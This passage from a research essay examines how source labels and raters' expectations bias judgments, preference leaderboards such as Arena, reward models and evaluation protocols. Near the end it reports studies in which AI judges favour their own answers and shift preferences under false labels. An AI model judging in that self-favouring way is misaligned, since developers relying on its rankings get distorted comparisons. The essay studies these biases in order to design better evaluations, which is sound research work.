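Experimenters make premise 1 true by design, but it supports the conclusion only if raters can find everything that matters in the text. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a counterexample. If a relative sends a text message asking for money, the reader worries that the relative is in trouble. If an acquaintance sends the same words, the reader suspects a scam, because acquaintances rarely ask. The reader can't check either story from the message alone, so the sender is part of the evidence. Many model outputs are also impossible to check from the text alone. For example, a sentence that calls a dose safe reads the same whether or not the dose is safe. This objection doesn't justify the label effect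 that Zhu and colleagues found, because their online workers were judging readability, which they could assess from the paragraphs in front of them, and their judgments still shifted in favour of text labelled human.

Whether Premise 2 holds depends on what the experimenter asks. "Is this answer correct?" is a question about the text, but "Is this a good poem?" may not be about the text alone, if part of what makes a poem good is that somebody achieved something by writing it. In the breakup-advice experiment, participants also rated whether the author seemed to have had similar feelings. That question is about the author, and a true label is better evidence for answering it than anything in the text.

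Because sources differ in reliability, a rater's estimate of whether an answer is correct should depend on who wrote it, even though whether it is correct does not. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes a source by two numbers: the chance $p$ that it reports a claim if the claim is true, and the chance $q$ that it reports the claim if it is false. A perfect source has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. If $p = q$, the source is a randomiser, and its reports should not change our beliefs. Most sources fall in between, so how much a report should change our beliefs depends on its source.

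A source label is evidence about an answer if sources in that category are more or less reliable than others, although Mitrevska and colleagues write that a label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". Raters can learn little about any one answer from the label "AI", because it covers both very weak and very strong models. They can learn more from the name of a model with a known error rate. By the same reasoning, a label should change a rater's belief only as far as the sources really differ in accuracy on that kind of question. Raters therefore make an error when an AI label lowers their trust in answers that are as accurate as a doctor's.

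### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a newer model is right 90% of the time and an older one 60%. Both sound confident in 95% of their right answers and 85% of their wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a rater should assign to an answer. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The rater starts from the odds that the source implies and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence, which is how often that evidence occurs with right answers divided by how often it occurs with wrong ones. For a confident answer from the newer model,

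$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.95}{0.85} \approx 9 \times 1.12 \approx 10.1$$

which is a probability of 91%. For the older model the odds are 1.5 × 1.12, or about 1.68, which is 63%.

The rater then checks the answer. Suppose the check turns up an apparent error in 60% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. Finding an apparent error then divides the odds that the answer is right by 0.60/0.03, or 20, and finding none multiplies them by 0.97/0.40, or about 2.4. The last column of the table is for a rater who doesn't know which model wrote the answer and considers the two models equally likely.

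| What the rater knows about the answer | Newer model | Older model | Source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| It sounds confident | 91% | 63% | 77% |
| It sounds confident, and a check finds an apparent error | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| It sounds confident, and a check finds nothing | 96% | 80% | 89% |

The confident tone raises the chance that an answer is right by only one to three points, because wrong answers have it nearly as often as right ones. Knowing the source changes the odds by a factor of six, so a rater who dismisses the label as irrelevant but is impressed by the tone is relying on the weaker evidence. A hedge would be more useful than a confident tone, since these models hedge 15% of their wrong answers and only 5% of their right ones. It would cut the odds that an answer is right to a third of what they were, leaving the newer model's answer with a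 75% chance of being right and the older one's with a 33% chance.

When a rater checks an answer, the result should count for more than the label. If an answer from the newer model has an apparent error, the rater should trust it less than an unchecked answer from the older model. The rater should also trust the newer model less. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes how people can revise their trust in a source by comparing its claims with their own beliefs. If someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you think it slightly more likely, but you also trust them less. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that the newer model deserves its reputation, and thinks that if it doesn't, it is no better than the older one. One confident answer with an apparent error should reduce that 80% to about 58%. This method can go wrong when the rater's own belief is wrong,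 because a correct answer then lowers their trust in a good source.

In this calculation, the label multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the answer is right or wrong. In signal detection terms, it moves the rater's criterion without changing discrimination. Source reliability can therefore justify being more lenient with everything from a good source. It doesn't directly justify the fallacy experiment's result, in which the human label helped only the bad reasoning. The best defence of those participants is that a busy reader may sensibly spend less time checking a trusted source, but this applies better to someone scrolling through comments than to people whose only task was to judge the reasoning.

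### Acting on a belief and reporting it

Forensic scientists have argued about a similar problem for years. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, imagines an examiner who can't easily tell whether a smudged fingerprint matches a suspect's. The examiner then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. Confessions are usually true, so the examiner is now more likely to be right. But the jury will also hear about the confession, and will treat the match as independent evidence even though it is partly based on the confession. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because examiners who use such information to improve their own accuracy make the court more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

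A rater who lets a model's reputation into a rating can also lead a developer to count that reputation twice. In the example above, the rater who finds an apparent error in the newer model's answer should privately believe that the answer is 33% likely to be right. Suppose the rater reports that figure to a developer, who treats it as fresh evidence and combines it with the model's 90% record. The developer multiplies the odds by nine a second time and arrives at 82%. If the rater had ignored the source and started from even odds, the report would have been 5% for either model, and the developer could have combined it with each model's record to get the correct 33% and 8%.

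Developers seldom do this calculation, but they make the same mistake if they use labelled ratings to compare models. Suppose that the newer model's reputation is wrong and it is right only 60% of the time. Raters who believe the reputation and don't check will still put its confident answers at 91% and the older model's at 63%. The average ratings will seem to confirm a lead that doesn't exist, and hiring more raters won't help if they have all heard the same reputation. Thompson makes this point about forensic evidence, which loses its power to correct a mistaken investigation once other evidence has influenced it. His example is Josiah Sutton, a young Texan wrongly convicted of rape. The victim knew about the DNA evidence when she identified him in court, and the DNA analyst knew that she had identified him, so each mistake seems to have supported the other.

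In *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) challenge the widely accepted philosophical principle that anyone drawing a conclusion should use all the relevant evidence they have. They argue that the principle fits a judge, who must weigh everything, but not a fingerprint examiner whose result will serve as evidence for someone else. In their view, the examiner should use only information that bears on how to read the fingerprint, such as the surface it came from. Their test is whether the information would still change the probability of the evidence if one already knew the answer.

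By that test, the label in the worked example is irrelevant to the rater's report, because both models sound confident equally often when right and equally often when wrong. Real models may differ in this. If the older model sounded confident in only 50% of its wrong answers, its confident tone would be much stronger evidence of a right answer, and its confident answers would be right 74% of the time instead of 63%. The label would then help the rater interpret the text, and hiding the label would lose information.

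Some forensic scientists reject the restriction. According to Sikorski and Gebharter, Curley and colleagues think experienced examiners should use context because it can make them more accurate, and one experiment suggests that knowing DNA results sometimes has this effect. Kukucka replies that a person with no training could do well by copying the DNA result, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert. This reply seems right when someone else will combine the examiner's verdict with the DNA result, but it has less force when nobody will. If a single rater's verdict decides whether an answer goes out to a customer, and no later step considers the model's record, the rater should take that record into account. Nobody has tested directly whether examiners' use of context leads to worse verdicts, though Sikorski and Gebharter cite a simulation that supports the worry that it does.

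### A poem

The case for counting authorship is strongest in art. According to *The Vanity of Small Differences* (Liao, Meskin and Fletcher, 2020), the dominant view among philosophers of art is that an artist's intentions and achievement, and the historical setting of a work, are relevant to how good it is. One work may be better than another because making it was a greater achievement, or because of its commentary on an earlier work. A reader who holds this view can reasonably consider the fact that a program wrote a sonnet when judging how good the sonnet is.

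Ordinary people seem to share part of this view. Newman and Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) used five experiments to study why people value original artworks above identical copies. According to the British Psychological Society, they concluded that people value the creative performance as well as the finished object, and also think the artist's touch gives the object a special quality. Liao and colleagues surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries, which computer-controlled looms had woven from his designs. Visitors who agreed more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's "essence" rated them higher, by about 0.24 points on a 7-point scale for each extra point of agreement. This correlation doesn't show that the belief raised the ratings, because people who love a tapestry may agree with any flattering statement about it. The researchers tried to change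 visitors' beliefs by telling half of them about the looms beforehand, but this made no significant difference to the beliefs.

Evidence of how people value art can't settle whether they should value it that way. The defence of letting the label count applies to ratings of how good a poem is, but hardly to ratings of how coherent it is, yet the creative-writing series found about the same penalty for coherence as for artistry. The defence also depends on what the text is for. *The Mind in the Object*, which studied material objects, found that people valued human origin in symbolic objects, but not in functional or merely aesthetic ones. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that disclosing AI authorship harmed readers' opinion of the author most when the writing was meant to connect two people. When the writing was meant to convince or to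 imagine, AI use was associated with higher perceived competence. The results for imaginative writing are therefore mixed, though judging an author competent is different from judging a poem good.

Readers who value human authorship but have to guess at it may double count in a different way. If they take a poem's beauty as a sign that a human wrote it, the "beauty-is-human" inference that Chen and colleagues describe, and then give the poem extra credit for human authorship, they have counted its beauty twice.

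A publisher choosing poems for readers who care about authorship should use ratings from people who saw the source labels, provided the labels are true. A developer training a model should not use such ratings, because no change to the model's text can satisfy readers' real preference for a human author.

### A medical answer the reader can't verify

Medical advice is good if it is right and the patient can use it, whoever wrote it. The label matters only as a sign of reliability, but it may be the best sign available to a patient who can't check the answer. Suppose wrong advice would harm the patient three times as much as right advice would help. Following the advice is then worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In the invented figures above, a confident answer is 91% likely to be right if it comes from the newer model and 63% likely if it comes from the older one,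 so the patient should follow only the newer model's answer. A patient who didn't know the source would put both at 77% and follow both, and would on average do worse by following the older model's answer than by ignoring it.

A patient who rates a medical answer is doing a different job from one who is deciding whether to rely on it. Thompson contrasts the physician who makes a diagnosis, and should use everything known about the patient, with the specialist who reads a test. In one study he cites, experts interpreting ultrasound images of the heart had a much higher false-positive rate when they also had the patient's history and symptoms. The physician already had that information and needed the specialist to report what was in the image. Similarly, a developer who collects ratings of medical answers needs the patient to report what was in the answer, such as whether it addressed the question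 or contradicted itself. A patient who can't judge whether the answer is correct can report little on that point beyond the model's reputation, so "I can't tell" would be a more useful response.

A patient who relies on the label also depends on its accuracy, so relying on it is reasonable only if whoever attaches it is reliable. Mitrevska and colleagues found no sign in their participants' brain responses that they could tell AI-generated faces from real ones, and conclude that viewers in this position have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. Their experiment had 30 participants and concerned faces, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug.

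### A proof the reader can check

A label should matter least when the output is a mathematical proof. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, argues that mathematicians publish only "transferable" proofs, whose steps alone can convince an expert who doesn't know how they were produced. He contrasts these with a fast test of whether a number is prime, which picks smaller numbers at random. If the number is not prime, each pick has at least a three-in-four chance of exposing it, so the chance that it passes ten picks is below one in a million. But a reader who sees only the list of picks has to trust that the author chose them at random and, as the blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) points out, the author might have cherry-picked them. A reader has to extend the same trust when a model reports that its program passed ten random tests.

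Easwaran also finds a similar distinction between acting and reporting in mathematics. Mathematicians will rely on an expert's word when deciding which conjecture to work on, but would not accept it as an argument in a journal. He says a lack of transferability is a defect only for someone contributing to the shared record, not for an individual deciding what to believe.

Experiments partly support this picture. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 students to rate how persuasive they found three arguments, from 0 to 100%. Only some participants saw the author's name. An informal argument by Timothy Gowers gained 8 points from his name. A visual argument gained 17 points from J. E. Littlewood's name among the researchers but not among the students, many of whom objected that a picture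 is not a proof. A formal proof from a textbook gained nothing, and neither did a harder one by George Pólya in a second experiment. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that a famous name affects only the uncertainty that remains after reading the argument. This agrees with the Bayesian calculation, in which the source matters less as the check becomes more decisive.

Their third experiment is less reassuring, because the names still raised ratings of the informal and visual arguments even though the 214 mathematicians were told to use "only the information" in the argument, which makes premise 2 explicit. This is consistent with Thompson's view that people can't remove the influence of context by willpower because they don't notice it. In a study he describes, shoppers tended to prefer whichever pair of socks lay furthest to the right, but they denied that position had influenced them and attributed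 their choice to the socks themselves. The third experiment's result for the textbook proof fell only a little short of significance (t = 1.83, p of about .07), so a small effect of authority on formal proofs remains possible.

An expert can reasonably remain uncertain about a proof after reading every line. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014), in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, argue that mathematicians sometimes gain high confidence from authority and sometimes aren't fully convinced by proofs they have read. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, discusses accepted proofs with nontrivial mistakes that other experts can correct without major new mathematics. A mathematician who wants to build on a long proof may therefore sensibly consider its author's record. A rater judging whether line 12 follows from line 11 has much less reason to, because the rater can check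 the step, and knowing the author's record would only make a mistake easier to miss.

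## Expectations in preference data and how to measure them

A rater who considers a model's reputation may judge a single answer more accurately, but the developer who collects the votes can no longer separate the effect of reputation from the effect of quality. The statistical model that turns votes into rankings shows how the two effects combine and how much reputation can distort the rankings.

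### The expectation term

Leaderboards and reward models both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each language model a quality score $q$ and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(q_A - q_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

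Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Now suppose that raters also have an expectation $e$ about each model, and that a weight $\lambda$ sets how much it affects their votes. (This $\lambda$ is not the one used earlier for the strength of a human label.) The formula becomes

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \lambda(e_A - e_B)\big)$$

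Only the difference in expectations matters, so a general belief that AI is clever cancels out.

If A and B are equally good and the expectation term $\lambda(e_A - e_B)$ is 0.2, A wins $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, of the votes. Leaderboards usually convert such leads to the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of $\Delta$ points means an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$. One unit in the Bradley-Terry formula equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, Elo points, so A appears to lead by about 35 points. If only half of the raters recognise A's reply and the others have no expectation, A wins 52.5% of the votes and its lead is about 17 points.

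The figure of 0.2 is invented, but experiments have measured larger label effects. In an experiment with true and swapped labels, the label's contribution is half the difference between the log odds in the two conditions. This was 0.28 (48 points) for the people who judged Queneau's literary styles, and 0.67 to 0.81 (116 to 141 points) for Zhu and colleagues' online workers. However, those labels distinguished people from AI, and none of the experiments described here gives a figure for human raters choosing between two named models.

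The expectation term cannot be estimated from votes alone. If it is the same in every vote, it becomes part of the fitted scores, and two equally good models end up 0.2 apart. One of them then gets about 55% of the votes, which is distinguishable from 50% after about 400 votes. Collecting more votes makes this false difference look more certain without correcting it.

### What a reward model learns from these votes

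A reward model has the same form, except that it scores texts:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

It has no access to the names raters saw or what they expected, so it can attribute the votes only to properties of the text.

Suppose model A ends 80% of its replies with a bulleted summary and model B ends 20% of its replies with one. The models are equally good and raters don't care about summaries, but they see the models' names, which adds an expectation term of 0.2 to the log odds in A's favor. When only one reply in a pair has a summary, that reply comes from A 94% of the time. The reply with the summary therefore wins about 54.4% of these votes, or log odds of 0.18. A reward model that predicts the votes well will assign a summary a value of about 0.18, nearly nine tenths of the effect of the name. Training against this reward then pushes the language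 model to add a summary to every reply.

Hiding the names doesn't necessarily prevent this. If raters recognise A by its summaries and expect more from A, the summaries do win votes, but only because of what raters believe about A. The reward model will then give higher scores for whichever features reveal the favoured source. The gain may also be temporary, because a summary no longer identifies A once every model adds one.

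The operators of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) have dealt with a related problem by adding terms to the formula. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for the differences between two replies in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

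Researchers could add an expectation term to the regression in the same way, but it would be harder to measure than word count because they would have to ask people what they expect. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis is observational. A reply that sets out its reasoning may be both longer and better, and a regression can't fully separate the effects of length and quality. Similarly, if raters recognise a model by the length and formatting of its replies, the style terms will absorb part of the expectation effect together with any real liking for that style.

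### How Arena hides names

Arena ranks models using people's votes between two unnamed models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that the platform had collected over 240,000 votes, which agreed well with those of expert raters. This agreement shows that the crowd's votes are not just noise, but it is weaker evidence that they are free of expectations, because experts and the public may recognise the same models and have heard the same claims about them.

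According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear immediately after the vote, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models and compare them side by side, and Arena collects those votes for research. A developer who pooled them with the blind votes to train a reward model would include votes that the names could have influenced.

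Users can try to get around the anonymity by asking a model its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a stricter filter from July 2025, which uses a language model to label conversations in which the user directly tries to extract the model's identity. Arena discards those conversations and any associated with them. Fewer than 4% of votes received this label. In January 2026 Arena began applying the filter more consistently, as part of a wider repair of its data processing that barely changed the rankings.

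If 4% of voters learned the models' names and had an expectation term of 0.2, the leak would shift the win rate between two equally good models by 0.2 percentage points, or between one and two Elo points. Accidental leaks on this scale matter little. The filter cannot catch a voter who recognises a model's style without asking which model it is, and there is no count of how often that happens. Deliberate vote manipulation is a bigger threat. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a simulated attacker changed the rankings with roughly a thousand votes on a platform without defences.

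Arena's video leaderboards began on Discord, where several people could vote on the same pair of videos. The models' names appeared after two votes, so Arena counted only votes cast before then. Since the leaderboards moved to Arena's own website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

Laboratories also use Arena to test models before release. Under the platform's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an unreleased model appears under an anonymous label until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000) or the provider withdraws it. The provider then gets the result privately. If the provider later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Voters don't see the name before voting in either period, so the displayed name can't directly cause a change in the score after release. The score could change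 because the prompts and voters are different, or because people who have used the new model elsewhere now recognise it.

#### Blind votes inside a chat with a named model

Arena's own calculations come closest to including a term for expectations in a change made in 2026. In March, Arena began converting 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a model of their choice, into blind battles between two randomly drawn models. The votes had two new biases, one towards the model on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. Since May, Arena has included a term for each bias in the Bradley-Terry fit to remove them from the models' scores.

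Users might favour a model from the same organisation because they recognise its style and already trust it, which would be an expectation effect. But they may also have chosen the first model because they like how the company's models write, or a related model may continue the conversation more smoothly. The added term removes all three effects, including any real advantage in continuing the conversation. Arena's changelog doesn't report how large the same-organisation advantage was. Comparing users who chose their first model with users whom Arena randomly assigned one would separate at least the effect of prior taste.

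### Standards that rise even when names are hidden

Raters' expectations of AI in general can change even when model names are hidden. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed, because the company had published a fixed version or the weights were public. Voters could choose one reply, call a tie or say both were bad.

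The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This share averaged 17.1% across all the votes studied, and rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in fourteen pairs that met often in both years. The ranking was steadier, with no trend in 2024 in the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold. If the two replies have perceived qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, a voter rejects both when

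$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

where $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept. A higher $r$ produces more rejections but needn't affect which reply seems better. This is the same cancellation as in the Bradley-Terry formula, where a general expectation drops out of a comparison. It does not drop out of a thumbs-up, a star rating or a judgment that a reply is acceptable.

The rise also appeared among returning voters, identified by network address. When the same voter judged the same pair at least a month apart, "both are bad" votes rose by 2.30 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues found that prompt language, difficulty, reply length and changes to the website did not account for the trend. They could not observe which other AI systems voters had used, so it remains an inference that better models raised people's standards.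 Voters might instead have kept the same threshold but become better at noticing flaws.

These rejections can still affect a leaderboard. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, which pulls their scores together. If a model wins 60% of the votes that pick a winner, and the share of rejections rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, its lead shrinks from about 59 to 54 Elo points (ignoring ordinary ties). This happens even though neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins 60% of those votes.

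The remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the comparisons. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average trend across eighteen frequently judged models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Models with fixed versions still receive new prompts, so a stricter check would reuse the same prompts and replies.

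### Comparing a model before and after preference training

Both problems arise when a developer tests whether preference training improved a model, usually through a blind comparison of replies from the earlier and trained versions. Preference training tends to change a model's style consistently, so someone who has used many chatbots may recognise the trained version from the length, layout or tone of its replies. Raters who know that the project aims to improve the model may expect that version to be better. Paid raters who work on the same project for weeks probably get more practice at recognising the trained version than Arena's visitors do.

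Suppose the trained version wins 60% of the blind votes, an apparent lead of 70 Elo points. If 70% of raters recognise it and their expectation adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning, its real lead in quality is about 0.265, which would win only 56.6% of the votes, or 46 Elo points. About a third of the apparent improvement would come from raters' beliefs about which version they were reading. Raters who associate the polished style with empty answers would instead mark the trained version down, and the comparison would understate the improvement. A developer therefore can't apply a standard discount, because even the sign of the expectation term may differ between groups of raters.

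Collecting ratings at different times adds a separate error. If raters judged the earlier version in January and the trained one in April, and their standards rose as fast as those of Arena's voters, their rejection rate would be about five percentage points higher for the trained version even if its replies were equally good. Having raters judge both versions in the same weeks avoids this error.

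The version that raters saw also matters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Hiding model names does not prevent this problem, because the votes may be fair to a model that the public never receives. Arena says that companies wanting a leaderboard score for an early release must now confirm in writing that the test version is identical to the one they will release.

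### What each control can show

Hiding names removes the effect of the label and takes almost no effort, but some of the expectation term remains if raters can still identify the source. The developer can measure how easy the source is to identify by asking a separate group which reply in each pair came from the trained version. If a share $a$ of the group's guesses is right and raters act on their own guesses with the same accuracy, the shift in the log odds is roughly $(2a-1)$ times the full expectation term. The shift is zero at 50% accuracy, and at 85% a term of 0.2 becomes 0.14, the amount in the example above. People who know that their task is to spot the trained version will probably do better than raters who are thinking about quality, so the group's accuracy is roughly an upper limit on the raters'.

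Random labelling assigns the models' names to replies by coin toss. Each vote may still be biased, but the names no longer go with particular features of the text, so a reward model fitted to the votes can't learn a name's effect through bulleted summaries or any other feature. Swapped labels do the same if half of the raters see the true names and the other half see them reversed. Both methods make some labels false, and a rater who recognises a model's style may stop believing the labels. Researchers also need to tell participants about the false labels afterwards, particularly if the replies gave medical or legal advice that someone might follow.

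An experiment can separate the effect of a model's name from the effect of its text by independently varying which model raters are told they are seeing and which one they actually see. Morabito and colleagues did this with whole chatbots, but they reported changes in people's impressions instead of comparing ratings after use. An experiment on preference data has to compare those ratings, because developers train on the votes.

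Researchers can also ask raters before the task what they expect, and afterward which model they think wrote each reply. The answers show whether the labels changed expectations, which helps to interpret a null result. They can't show by themselves that a belief changed a vote, because liking a reply may also shape the guess. Asking for a guess beside every rating also encourages raters to look for clues. As a compromise, researchers can ask a random half of the raters during the task and the rest only at the end, then check whether the two halves voted differently.

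A rater's belief about the source may affect whether they accept a wrong answer, but it can't change how many responses match an answer key. If the trained version wins more votes without giving more correct answers, the gain must come from something else, such as style, expectation or qualities that the answer key doesn't measure. The answer key alone isn't enough to tell which, and it doesn't help with advice, humour or tone, where raters' preferences may be the only evidence available.

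### A protocol with told and received versions

These controls work best in one experiment. A developer comparing an earlier version of a model with a preference-trained one could proceed as follows.

1. Fix both versions and generate one reply from each to the same prompts, about half of which have answers that a rater could check. Remove any place where a reply names its model, but leave the style alone.
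2. Ask a separate group to guess which reply in each pair came from the trained version, without rating anything.
3. Randomly assign the main raters to see no names, true names or swapped names. Tell all three groups that they are comparing two versions of a model. Run the groups in the same weeks, and include some fixed pairs of replies from an earlier project.
4. Before the first pair, ask a random half of each group how many comparisons out of ten they expect the trained version to win.
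5. For every pair, ask which reply is better, and ask separately whether each reply is acceptable. Where the answer is known, also ask whether each reply is correct.
6. At the end, ask raters which version they think wrote a few of the replies and whether they believed the names. Keep everyone in the main analysis, including those who doubted the names.

The first result comes from the choices. The table uses invented votes that match the earlier example, and "quality" means the trained version's real lead.

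| What raters see | Trained version wins | Log odds | What the log odds contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No names | 60.0% | 0.405 | Quality + recognition |
| True names | 66.0% | 0.665 | Quality + name |
| Swapped names | 46.6% | −0.135 | Quality − name |

Averaging the last two rows gives the trained version's quality lead, 0.265. Half the difference between them gives the effect of the name, 0.40. Subtracting the quality lead from the first row leaves 0.14 for recognition. The calculation assumes that raters who see a name go by it and ignore their own guess. If they partly trust their guess, some of the recognition effect stays in the average, so the calculation will overstate the quality lead and understate recognition. The guesses from step 2 and the doubts from step 6 help show how large this error is.

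In Arena's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, several parts of a player can contribute to its strength. A developer could treat a model's text and its displayed name as two such parts and estimate the contribution of each from all the named votes at once. This would also extend the design to more than two models.

The second result comes from the judgments of correctness, which fill six cells. In each cell, $F$ is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. Its first subscript is the version that wrote the reply (E for earlier, T for trained), and its second is the version named to the rater (0 for none).

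| Reply written by | No name | Named as earlier version | Named as trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | $F_{E0}$: errors accepted in a blind test | $F_{EE}$: errors accepted under the true name | $F_{ET}$: errors accepted when oversold |
| Trained version | $F_{T0}$: errors accepted in a blind test | $F_{TE}$: errors accepted when undersold | $F_{TT}$: errors accepted under the true name |

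The difference $F_{T0}-F_{E0}$ is the change in the false-positive rate that Wen and colleagues measured in their blind test. The effect of the trained version's name on the acceptance of errors is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(F_{ET}-F_{EE})+(F_{TT}-F_{TE})\right]$$

The same calculation for right answers shows whether the name made raters more lenient with everything or worse at telling right from wrong. Raters see two replies together, though, so a poor reply may make the other look more accurate. Showing another group one reply at a time would avoid this but require more raters.

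The name effect is much easier to detect than the recognition effect. With 80% power at the 5% level, detecting a name effect of 0.40 takes about 100 votes in each of the two named groups. Detecting a recognition effect of 0.14 takes about 2,500 votes in each of the three groups, and more in practice, because votes from the same rater are not independent. A small pilot could therefore detect a large name effect but miss a recognition effect. Developers who always hide names care mainly about recognition, so they need the larger experiment.

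### AI judges

Language models can also respond to a name, so replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for ten titles and then judge all 30 posts with no labels, true labels and two sets of false labels. Gemini chose its own posts as best 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% when they were labeled as its own and 51.4% when they were labeled as Claude's. Across all the judges, false labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points, and scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by up to 12. The sample is small, and Saraf and colleagues don't explain how votes on ten titles produce such exact percentages, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.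 Their direction agrees with the experiment on Queneau's styles, in which AI judges followed labels more than people did.

Hiding the names removes that effect, but AI judges still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 real questions from clinicians, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. All eight judges favoured themselves, placing their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. On the 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, the advantage was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The study used only true names, so a name's own effect may be larger than this small change suggests. The judges probably prefer the style or reasoning habits that they share with their own answers, which would be more taste than expectation.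 A judge might also rightly see merits in its answer that the others miss, but the physicians' review that could test this was unfinished. If a developer compares two versions of a model using a judge from the same family as the trained version, hiding the names won't stop the judge from favouring the family style. Having judges from several companies rank the same fixed answers would at least expose the difference, and the swapped-name groups in the protocol can include AI judges at little extra cost.
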